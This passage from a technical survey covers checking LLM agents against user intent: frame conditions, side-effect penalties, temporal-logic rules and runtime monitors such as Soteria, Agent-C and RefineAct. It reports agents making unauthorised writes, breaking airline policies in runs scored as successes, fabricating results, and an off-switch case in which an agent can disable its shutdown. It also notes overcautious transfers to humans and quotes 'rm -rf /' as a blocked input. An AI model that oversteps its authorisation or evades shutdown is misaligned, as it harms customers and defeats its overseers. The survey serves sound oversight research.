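Success rates were a poor guide to which models overstepped. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The tasks were built to tempt an agent into overstepping, so these rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday office work.

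### When the condition is too strict

Frame conditions can also produce false rejections. Cancelling R1 frees a seat on the Thursday plane, adds a line to the airline's log and sends the customer a confirmation email. If M contains only R1's status and the refund list, the checker rejects every correct run.

Adding the seats, the log and the outgoing email to M fixes this but allows too much, since the agent could then email anyone. It is safer to allow each consequence only in a limited form, such as one more free seat on the Thursday flight and one email to the customer. SABench's rule for marking emails as read similarly ties the extra write to one that the user requested.

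Some false rejections come from disagreement about what a request permits. To test SABench's boundaries, three people outside the research team judged 106 possible writes without knowing the checker's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the checker on 72 of those. All six disagreements were over writes that the checker flagged but most judges considered authorised. SABench therefore leans towards strictness, although the 28 writes without a clear majority suggest that people don't agree on where some boundaries lie.

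The share of runs with a violation also depends on the choice of policy. It falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if the checker allows any extra action on an item that the user had authorised the agent to change, and to 7.6% if it counts only writes that people outside the organisation can see. An airline might reasonably choose a looser rule for internal notes and the strict one for payments.

In a live database, other customers' bookings also cause false rejections. It is then fairer to replace the starting state in the comparison with the state that would have existed if the agent had done nothing, but that state is harder to know.

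### Penalising side effects without a list

In 2018 and 2019, researchers tried to do without lists altogether. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by collecting numerical rewards, and they subtracted a penalty for disturbing the environment:

reward for the task − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β weights the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that would walk around a vase but still break eggs to make an omelette. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from a shortcut through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette.

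The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes that would have happened anyway, such as a diner eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If s′ is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for the intact vase until it puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, then projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects.

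Even "doing nothing" can mean different things. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that an idle agent differs from one that nobody deployed, since an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

The distance d also needs a definition. Relative reachability measures how many options an action closes off:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ_y max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

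N is the number of possible states, and reach(s, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state s to state y. In the simplest case it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If all ten states of a small world would be reachable after doing nothing, but only six are reachable after the action, the penalty is 4/10. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one.

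Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and measures how much each action changes its ability to pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, with later rewards counting for less. The agent scales and weights this penalty, then subtracts it from its reward for the task. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise an agent could disable its own off-switch without penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a test that involved pushing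 a crate.

The simplest version of their method failed the off-switch test. The agent has two steps to disable the switch before it is shut down. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so both choices give it almost the same future reward. With the paper's settings and an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, that reward is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. A version that looked several steps ahead could correct this, but it needed a model of how the environment behaves.

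Both groups ran their experiments on small grids, where an agent can learn what it could still reach or achieve from each square. An agent can't do this exhaustively for an airline's database. The penalty's weight must also be set carefully. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with too high a weight never finished the task, because finishing ended the episode and the agent could then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) loosens some of these requirements by accepting any scoring function in place of the Q values and adjusting the weight during operation, with a formal guarantee on the rate of violations.

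Penalties of this kind measure how large a change is, not whether the user permitted it. Relative reachability would give an unrequested comment on a support ticket a penalty close to zero, because the comment closes off almost no options. Cancelling R1 could get a large penalty because it may be irreversible, even though the customer asked for it.

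## Stating how the result must be reached

Conditions on the result, including frame conditions, don't specify how the agent must reach it. Suppose the airline requires its agents to check that a booking is eligible for a refund before cancelling it, and to take the refund amount from the booking record. Here are two runs on the flight request.

| Step | Permitted run | Forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
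| 1 | List the customer's bookings | List the customer's bookings |
| 2 | Check R1's eligibility: eligible | Cancel R1 |
| 3 | Look up R1's price: £420 | Check R1's eligibility: eligible |
| 4 | Cancel R1 | Refund £420 for R1 to the card |
| 5 | Refund £420 for R1 to the card | |

Both runs leave R1 cancelled, R2 active and one refund of £420 on the card, so a check of the final state passes both. In the forbidden run, the agent made up the amount, which happened to be right. It also cancelled R1 before checking whether the customer would get any money back. If the booking had been non-refundable, the same first two steps would have meant that the customer lost the ticket without a refund.

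This customer has no reason to complain about the forbidden run. The intended outcome covers only end results, so passing the run isn't a false acceptance in the sense used so far. Rules about how the result is reached usually come from the airline, which also has to consider future cancellations.

### Requirements that need the trace

A checker needs the trace to test the order of steps, the source of a value, or whether the agent got confirmation. For example, an agent may be required to get a "yes" from the customer before cancelling a booking, but the bookings table looks the same whether or not the agent asked.

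Some rules forbid actions that leave the final state unchanged, such as reading private data, or cancelling R2 and then reactivating it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a shop's agent disclosed order details to a user whose identity it had not checked. A second model, which was meant to block such disclosures, missed it.

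Many runs that benchmarks score as successes break rules of this kind. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) wrote formal rules for the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench and applied them to four models running without safeguards. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of the airline runs that the benchmark counted as complete broke at least one rule, as did 9% to 26% of the retail runs. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports 27% to 78% for three models on the original τ-bench, but it also counts faults such as leaving a customer's question unanswered, and it relies on GPT-5 as the judge.

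In one of the airline runs, the agent cancelled two reservations without checking whether the customer had already used any of the flights, and τ²-bench gave it full marks. The researchers also count it as a violation that the agent first upgraded one reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. This is more debatable, because τ²-bench compares the whole database and the run still passed, so the benchmark's own solution presumably contains the same upgrade.

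### Temporal logic over finite traces

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it for checking programs in 1977, using traces that never end. Agent runs do end, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) credits the version for finite traces to De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). Its main operators are:

- G φ ("always"): φ holds at this step and every later one.
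- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at this step or a later one.
- X φ ("next"): there is a next step, and φ holds there.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.
- φ W ψ ("weak until"): the same as "until", except that ψ may never hold if φ holds to the end.

The rule that an eligibility check on the same booking must precede every cancellation is then

for every booking b: ¬cancel(b) W eligible(b)

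The symbol ¬ means "not". The term cancel(b) is true at a step where the agent cancels b, and eligible(b) is true at a step where a check on b returns "eligible". The formula means that the agent does not cancel a booking until that booking has passed its check. Plain "until" would be wrong because it would also require a check on R2, which nobody wants to cancel. The permitted run satisfies the formula, and the forbidden run breaks it at step 2.

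The words "for every booking b" are easy to leave out. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) offers a shorthand, Before(check, cancel), that compares only the first use of each tool. An agent could check R1, cancel it, and then cancel R2 without a check, and the shorthand would still be true. The language also has quantifiers and custom tests that can express the stricter rule, but whoever writes the rule has to notice that the shorthand is weaker.

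A path rule can also be too strict. One of He and colleagues' airline rules requires the agent to call a particular tool to confirm that the customer hasn't used any flight in the booking. An agent that instead worked this out correctly from the departure dates in the booking record would break the rule. Some of the violations counted above may therefore be harmless.

"Next" is stricter still, because it rules out any step in between. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies such rules to a demonstration with three cooperating agents. For example, after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting and the one after that must hand control back. Ten runs with a strong model broke no rules, but some runs with a small model in two of the roles did.

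### Why "eventually" has to wait

Suppose the airline also requires a confirmation email, written F email. If no email has been sent partway through the run, that is not yet a failure, because the next call might send one.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) handles this with four verdicts. At each step, a rule is satisfied or violated, either temporarily or permanently. The table shows the permitted run with an email added as step 6.

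| After step | ¬cancel(R1) W eligible(R1) | F email |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List bookings | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| 2. Eligibility check passes | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| 3–5. Price, cancellation, refund | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated |
| 6. Send email | permanently satisfied | permanently satisfied |

In the forbidden run, the first rule becomes permanently violated at step 2, and a program watching the run could have blocked that call. No single call permanently violates the email rule, so the program has nothing to block. The temporary violation becomes a failure only if the run ends without an email. With a deadline, such as "an email within three steps of the refund", the rule can fail during the run, as soon as three steps pass without an email.

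### Turning a path rule into a postcondition

If the state includes a log of the agent's calls, a path rule becomes an ordinary postcondition. He and colleagues use this method to verify plans. They add a step counter and a log for each tool that a rule mentions, and each log entry stores the step, the arguments and the result. The eligibility rule is then a test of the final state:

for every entry c in the cancellation log, there is an entry k in the eligibility log with k.step < c.step, k.booking = c.booking and k.result = "eligible"

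In the permitted run, the check is at step 2 and the cancellation at step 4, so the condition holds. In the forbidden run, the check is at step 3 and the cancellation at step 2, so it fails. Testing logs this way works well with predicates but badly with reference states, because two good runs will rarely have identical logs. A checker that uses a reference state would have to leave the logs out of the comparison and test them separately.

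To track where data comes from, He and colleagues tag each value in the plan with the tools whose results contributed to it. A refund amount taken from the booking lookup carries that tool's tag. If the plan has "420" written in directly, the amount has no tag and the rule fails.

The tag identifies the tool but not the particular call. A plan that looks up both bookings could therefore refund R2's price of £310 for R1 and still satisfy the rule. The postcondition "refunds for R1 add up to £420" would catch this, which is a good reason to check the result as well as the path. (The refund rule is an illustration. The 24 airline rules in the experiments compare the inputs and outputs of calls instead.)

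### How Soteria works

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, needs a contract for each tool and a set of policy rules. A language model drafts both from the policy document and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. A contract covers a single tool call, while a policy rule, like the eligibility rule above, connects several.

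When a request arrives, a language model writes a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a flowchart in which each stage can make a tool call, and the results of earlier stages determine which stage comes next. Common procedures such as cancelling or refunding have ready-made sub-plans with their own contracts, so the model mostly has to combine these sub-plans.

A program verifier called Dafny then tries to prove three things about the plan:

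- Every call meets its tool's precondition, given what the plan has established so far. Dafny treats the postconditions of earlier tools as facts.
- The plan can't get stuck at a stage with no way forward.
- Every path through the plan ends with all the policy rules true of the log.

He and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if that was within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires checking whether the customer has already used any of the flights, but the plan doesn't call that check. The log for the check is therefore empty at the end of every path, so the assertion fails for any path with a cancellation, and Dafny rejects the plan. The model then receives the failed rule and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one.

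It can do so because a monitor also checks every call during the run. Before a call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition, then adds the proposed call to the trace so far and tests the policy rules. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for another route in the plan. After a call, the monitor tests the tool's reply against the postcondition. When the task ends, it tests the "eventually" rules.

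The agent can recover from a failed precondition, but a failed postcondition aborts the run. If the cancellation tool returns a booking that is still active, the fault lies with the tool, as in Meyer's scheme, so a different choice by the agent may not help. Dafny's proof is also no longer valid, because all its later steps rely on the assumption that every tool meets its contract. Soteria lets the agent retry after a network error, because the tool has returned nothing that contradicts its contract.

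Aborting does not undo earlier steps. If the refund tool breaks its contract, R1 is already cancelled and the customer may have neither a ticket nor the money. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through an irreversible procedure can itself cause harm. Like ToolGate, Soteria checks the tool's reply and not the database.

### What Soteria achieved

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and other tools. They used four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three existing guardrail systems.

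Conformance, the share of tasks with no rule violation, was 100% for every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline for the same model and benchmark. The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 in retail, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, Opus often gathered everything it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change.

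The conformance score was perfect, but a result near 100% follows from the design, because the monitor blocks calls that break the same rules that determine the score. The score's value depends on how correct and complete those rules are. People validated them before use, but He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An agent that did something harmful that no rule covered would still count as conformant.

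Conformance also doesn't mean the user got what they asked for. With Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini conformed on every retail task but completed only 35.1%. "Task success" in this comparison requires both completion and conformance, which favours a system that enforces the rules. On completion alone, Soteria matched or beat every baseline in the airline and retail tasks, but on Toolathlon it did worse than the unguarded agent with two of the models. Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% of the Toolathlon tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without it, and Haiku 4.5 completed 9.3% with it and 16.3% without it.

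Most of the measured benefit came from the monitor. In airline tests that added one component at a time, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 44% with an unverified plan to 46% with verification, 50% with sub-plans and 60% with the monitor. Gemini 3 Flash's rates were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. The margin over other monitors can be small. When He and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.4-mini airline test five times with only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the best baseline, a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec, averaged 48.0%, a difference within the noise.

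### Agent-C and AgentLTL

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, and AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, also use formal rules about the path. They differ from Soteria in what the rules can express and when the system acts.

| | Agent-C | AgentLTL | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules can refer to | calls, earlier outputs, current state of the tools | calls, outputs, counts, custom tests | calls, outputs, source of a value |
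| When it acts | while the model writes a call | after the run, or before each call | before the run, and before and after each call |
| "Eventually" rules | when the agent tries to finish | after the run | in the plan, and at the end of the run |

Agent-C's rules use five predicates: Before, After, Seq (one call and then another must occur), Forall and Exists. There is no "next" operator. Usefully, a rule can also query the current state. For example, a shop's policy might allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but the trace may not show how the customer paid. Agent-C can look this up before it allows the refund.

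After the model proposes a call, a solver tests whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. A duty such as "close every file you open" never blocks a call, because a later call could still fulfil it. Agent-C checks these duties when the agent tries to finish, and records an error if any are unmet.

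To handle confirmation, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called "action_confirmed", whose only effect is to record the customer's approval in the trace. This makes the confirmation rule easy to test, but because the agent itself calls the tool, passing the test shows only that the agent reported approval. Only the conversation shows whether the customer gave it.

All five models tested with Agent-C reached 100% conformance on τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks within the rules with Agent-C, compared with 76.5% without it. On 17 retail tasks in which the user tried to get something forbidden, the model carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. With Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks, however, AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%).

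AgentLTL has the fuller temporal logic, with all the operators listed above, and gives a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

It can also allow or block calls during a run, but only with rules that can be definitively broken before the run ends. To check the source of data, one of its rules requires every name, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal passes this rule automatically because it contains none of these items.

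Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic arithmetic procedures and found that responding more strictly to violations could lower scores. Under the milder setting, the system blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the agent immediately repeated it. This raised the average score of five models. The stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations, and three models scored lowest under it, even compared with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.596 without enforcement, 0.867 with the milder setting and 0.530 with the stricter one.

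Models that complied more closely with the rules were not always correct more often. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs with an average compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 but was right in only 43.3%. The rules came from one recorded solution per task, including its exact order of calls, so some of DeepSeek's violations may have been harmless reorderings. A path rule copied from a single good run can reject other valid runs, just as a reference state can reject other valid outcomes.

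## Translating a request into formal conditions

People wrote or checked most of the specifications described so far, such as Soteria's policy rules, but nobody writes or checks a specification for each customer's request. He et al. leave the task itself out of their definition of a conformant run.

To check the task as well, a system has to turn a request such as "Cancel my Thursday flight and get me the refund" into testable conditions within seconds. Several recent systems use a language model to do this.

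### The steps of a translation

The details vary, but a typical translation of the flight request has five steps:

1. The model extracts the goal (cancel and refund), the parameters (which booking, how much money) and any constraints, such as "only if I get everything back". Some parameters aren't in the sentence, so the system has to look up that "my Thursday flight" is R1 and that it cost £420.
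2. The model expresses these in a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the checker can read status(b), price(b) and refunded(b), the total refunded for booking b. A condition such as sorted_out(R1) would be useless because no program can evaluate it.
3. The model writes the conditions in a formal language or as code.
4. A parser checks the syntax, for example whether every name exists and every bracket closes.
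5. If the parser finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries again, usually up to a fixed limit.

The feedback in the last step can include more than syntax errors. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the general case. A model produces a formal version p of the request, and a solver S runs it and returns a record of what happened:

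e = S(p)

The record e may contain parsing errors, crashes, proof results, or a report that the conditions have no solution. A system can therefore catch a specification that requires R1 to be both cancelled and active, but not a consistent specification that describes the wrong result, because the solver runs it without error.

Some systems try to prevent such mistakes with rules for the model. *AuXSpec* (2026) has a model plan each postcondition before writing it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The plan must state what a correct output is, not how to compute one. Another rule bans operations that return an ordinary answer where there should be none. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 420 − 840 = 0. A condition meant to require a full refund, "420 − refunded(R1) = 0", would therefore also accept an agent that paid the customer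 twice.

### Valid syntax, wrong meaning

Here are three possible translations of the flight request. All of them use the checker's vocabulary correctly, so they would pass the parser.

A: status(R1) = cancelled ∧ refunded(R1) = 420

B: status(R1) = cancelled → refunded(R1) = 420

C: for some booking b: status(b) = cancelled ∧ refunded(b) = price(b)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

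| End state | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 cancelled and £420 refunded for it | accept | accept | accept |
| Nothing done | reject | accept | reject |
| R2 cancelled instead and £310 refunded for it | reject | accept | accept |

Translation B requires a refund only if R1 is cancelled, so an agent that does nothing passes. Translation C doesn't identify which flight the customer meant. Since all three translations accept the correct result, testing them on a correct run wouldn't reveal that two are wrong.

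*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) defines a faithful specification as one that allows exactly the behaviour the requirement allows. If an incorrect program satisfies the specification, the specification may be too weak, or the model that wrote it may have copied the mistake from the program's code. Similarly, a model that has read the agent's plan to cancel R2 might write a condition about R2, so it is safer to translate the request before the agent starts planning.

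### How RefineAct works

Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, built a system that derives a specification from each request and uses it to check the agent's tool calls. They define an intent as a pair:

I = (G, C)

The goal G describes the desired end state, and C is a set of constraints. A plan is correct if its end state satisfies G and every state along the way satisfies all the constraints in C.

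GPT-4o-mini translates the request into Prolog, a programming language made up of logical facts and rules that other programs can query. It has to produce exactly one "user_goal" fact, even if the request involves several steps. The fact contains a name for the goal, a list of parameters and a list of constraint labels. For the flight it might be:

user_goal(cancel_and_refund, [param(booking, r1), param(amount, 420)], [eligibility_check])

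A Prolog interpreter checks the syntax, and the model gets up to three retries.

A second model, o1, then refines the goal into steps. This uses Hoare's rule of composition in reverse. To get from condition P to condition Q, the model looks for a condition M in between, so that one step leads from P to M and the next from M to Q. Each step names a tool and has its own precondition and postcondition:

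| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check R1's eligibility | none | eligibility_known |
| 2. Cancel R1 | eligibility_known | r1_cancelled |
| 3. Refund £420 | r1_cancelled | refund_complete |

The model can mark a step as needing the user's confirmation. It also lists risky patterns in tool inputs. For example, RefineAct always blocks "rm -rf /", which tries to delete every file on a computer, but allows other "rm -rf" commands if the user agrees.

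During the run, RefineAct keeps a list of the postconditions established so far and gives one of four verdicts on each proposed call:

- *Approved*: the precondition is on the list and the call can go ahead.
- *Approved with constraints*: the call is valid but needs the user's confirmation first.
- *Revision required*: the precondition is missing, or the agent is trying to finish before the last step's postcondition is on the list. RefineAct tells the agent what is missing.
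- *Action rejected*: the input matches a forbidden pattern.

After either of the last two verdicts, the agent has up to three attempts to propose something better. If it uses them all while trying to finish the task, the task ends with an explanation of what is missing. If it was trying to make an ordinary tool call, the last proposed call goes ahead anyway, so a missing precondition may only delay a bad call.

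### What RefineAct leaves unchecked

Batole and colleagues explain their system with a request to transfer $500 to Alice if the user's balance exceeds $1,000. The translation records the $1,000 threshold as a parameter of the goal, but neither of the refined steps uses it. The precondition for the transfer is balance_known(B), which means only that the agent has looked up the balance, so an agent that finds $600 in the account meets it. The user must also confirm the transfer and might stop it then, but none of the formal conditions requires the balance to exceed $1,000. The Prolog is valid, and the paper presents the example as a success.

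The flight steps above have the same fault, because the condition eligibility_known would be true even if the airline replied that R1 was not eligible for a refund.

The list of established facts can also be wrong, because RefineAct records a step's postcondition as satisfied once it has approved the call. It has no full model of the environment and, like ToolGate and Soteria, doesn't query the airline's database. If the cancellation tool left R1 active, the list would still contain r1_cancelled, so RefineAct would allow the refund and then let the agent finish. The definition of a correct plan refers to the states the plan produces, but the running system only compares labels.

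### RefineAct's results

Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools' replies. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 77% without RefineAct to 39% with it. The average score for completing the task well rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3. RefineAct added about 20 seconds to a task that otherwise took 34 seconds.

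RefineAct sent back 27% of the 1,081 proposed actions for revision and rejected 0.9% outright, so most of the blocked actions were steps taken out of order or attempts to finish early. The agent found an acceptable alternative for 68% of the actions sent back. This figure was 95% for software development, where the missing step was usually obvious, but 51% for smart-home devices and similar equipment.

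It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from checking against a specification, because the agent with RefineAct also received guidance based on a plan by o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and the experiment didn't test the plan without the checks. The paper also names GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model in one place and o1 in another. If only the RefineAct agent used o1, the comparison would be unfair.

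When a call needs the user's approval, RefineAct itself writes a confirmation into the trace, including the approval. It did this for 21.4% of the actions. GPT-4o then graded the runs, and it may have judged risky actions more leniently because the trace included the user's approval.

Batole and colleagues didn't measure how often the translations were correct. They call this the main threat to the validity of their results, because the system enforces the specification and not the user's goal.

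### Accuracy on short programs

Researchers have measured translation accuracy most carefully for short programs, because they can run a candidate postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, gave three models the descriptions of 164 Python functions. They counted a postcondition as correct if a reference program satisfied it on every test input. A condition that is always true would pass this test, so they also measured how many faulty programs each correct postcondition rejected.

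GPT-4 did best. When the prompt asked for a postcondition covering the whole function, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but the correct ones rejected only 52%. With ten attempts per function, GPT-4 wrote at least one correct single-aspect postcondition for 96% of the functions. The most common kind of check, which tests the type of the result (for example, that the refund is a number), was also the weakest. It appeared in nearly half of the 900 postconditions that the researchers labelled by hand.

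Endres and colleagues also tested the models' postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects, and the postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs considered. One of these bugs was in a function that should reverse a line's direction but kept only about ten digits of precision. GPT-4 wrote the condition that the new direction must equal the old one with its sign flipped, and the faulty version failed it.

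*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* tests whether models can write complete preconditions and postconditions, which accept every correct value and reject every incorrect one. The researchers adapted its 40 tasks from an existing benchmark and changed the details so that models couldn't rely on remembered answers. Each of 24 models made ten attempts per condition. An attempt counted as correct only if its result matched the reference condition's on every test.

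Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average, with 78% of its attempts correct, and the best open-weight models reached 47%. The study appeared in 2026 but used models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones would probably do better. No model wrote a correct postcondition for a function that finds the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 came close, but their conditions also counted repeated digits, so "11" passed as well as "ii".

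Such mistakes are easy to miss. The researchers' handwritten tests exercised every branch of the reference programs, but 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed those tests failed when the researchers added automatically generated ones. One added test used a vertical tab, a rare invisible character that some of Claude's conditions treated as a space. The researchers concede that the task description was arguably ambiguous on this point. A customer's request comes with no reference program or tests, so finding these mistakes requires other methods, which the next section covers.

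### Accuracy on plans

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to an agent's work. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, in which a model reads a plan in plain English and decides whether it is valid. The model had to translate the plan into variables and the permitted changes to them, including each action's preconditions and effects, and write a temporal logic formula stating that the goal is eventually reached. A program called NuSMV then searched for a way the plan could fail to reach the goal.

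| Model | Accuracy with translation | Unusable translations (excluded) | Accuracy when judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.1% | 34.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Counting the unusable translations as errors would lower GPT-5's accuracy to about 89%. Both models did better when they read the plan and judged it directly, so on these tasks the translation introduced more errors than the formal check removed. However, a person can inspect a formal model and find the mistake.

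The 95.9% measures whether the final verdict of "valid" or "invalid" was right. A faulty translation can still lead to the right verdict, so the figure doesn't show how many translations were faithful. Ramani and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed verification without fully capturing the original plan.

### Where the 24.8% to 34.2% figure comes from

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a much lower figure. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended problem. The survey calls specification the bottleneck in making agents safe.

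*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark on which GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on similar examples. These scores come from two 2024 models on a single benchmark, not from a range of studies.

The benchmark uses three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. The model reads a description of the starting state and the goal, then writes both in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. To check the result, Zuo and colleagues convert the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, add the facts that each goal implies, and test whether the graphs match. Comparing the text of the files would reject correct answers, because many PDDL files can describe the same problem.

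Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Checking the syntax and running a planner would therefore miss most of the wrong files, because a planner can solve a problem whether or not it is the right one.

However, the figure is a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a refund request. A large part of the errors came from the models adding object types that these worlds don't use, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this. The models also had to write out the whole starting state, which an agent's checker could read from the database. Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Their warning about "false assurance" doesn't depend on the exact percentage. If the specification is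 wrong, a formal check can approve a harmful plan, and the user then has more reason to trust the plan than if nobody had checked it.

### Splitting the request into small facts

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these errors by giving the model smaller questions. Their system, FormalJudge, checks an agent's trace in four stages. First, a model splits the request into simple facts the checker will need. Ordinary code then extracts what it can from the tools' replies, such as prices and dates, and the model supplies the rest. Next, the model writes rules in Dafny that combine the facts. Finally, Z3, the solver Dafny relies on, determines whether all the rules hold.

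In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if they fly, the hotel must start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The system extracts the costs and dates and tests two rules:

total ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which holds

flying → check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails

FormalJudge correctly rejects the booking, but the second rule mistranslates the request. The user asked for the hotel to start *on* the day of arrival, so the rule should use "=" instead of "≥". A hotel booking starting on 20 March would pass this rule, leaving the user with nowhere to stay for four nights. Z3 can't find this mistake because it works only from the formula.

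Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with language models that judged the same traces directly, using three benchmarks and agents based on seven models. They report an average improvement of 16.6%, but the gains varied widely. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, FormalJudge was 24 to 31 percentage points more accurate at detecting agents that had fabricated results. On VitaBench, whose delivery and travel tasks are closest to the flight example, the gain was 5 to 12 points.

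When the judge could write and run ordinary Python checks instead, FormalJudge's lead on VitaBench shrank to between 2 and 7 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this lead to the mathematical guarantees of a formal proof. That seems doubtful for rules like the two above, since 750 ≤ 800 gives the same result in Python and Dafny. Making the model separate the facts from the rules may matter more.

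The correct answers in these tests came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which was also the judge. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the majority of these models, and if most of them misread a request in the same way, their answer still counted as correct. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to splitting the request into constraints and extracting facts from the trace, the two steps that still depend on a language model.

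## Testing whether the conditions say what the user meant

A program can compare a specification with another written description, such as a set of tests or a second formula, but not with an intention that exists only in the user's head. It can therefore work out which end states the checker accepts (the set A), but not which ones the user would accept (the set I). Writing the intention down in more detail only produces another description that someone has to check.

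Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, therefore leave the final check to the user. Programs can help by testing a specification on outputs someone has already judged, picking out the cases most worth asking about, or restating the specification in words the user can read.

### Soundness and completeness

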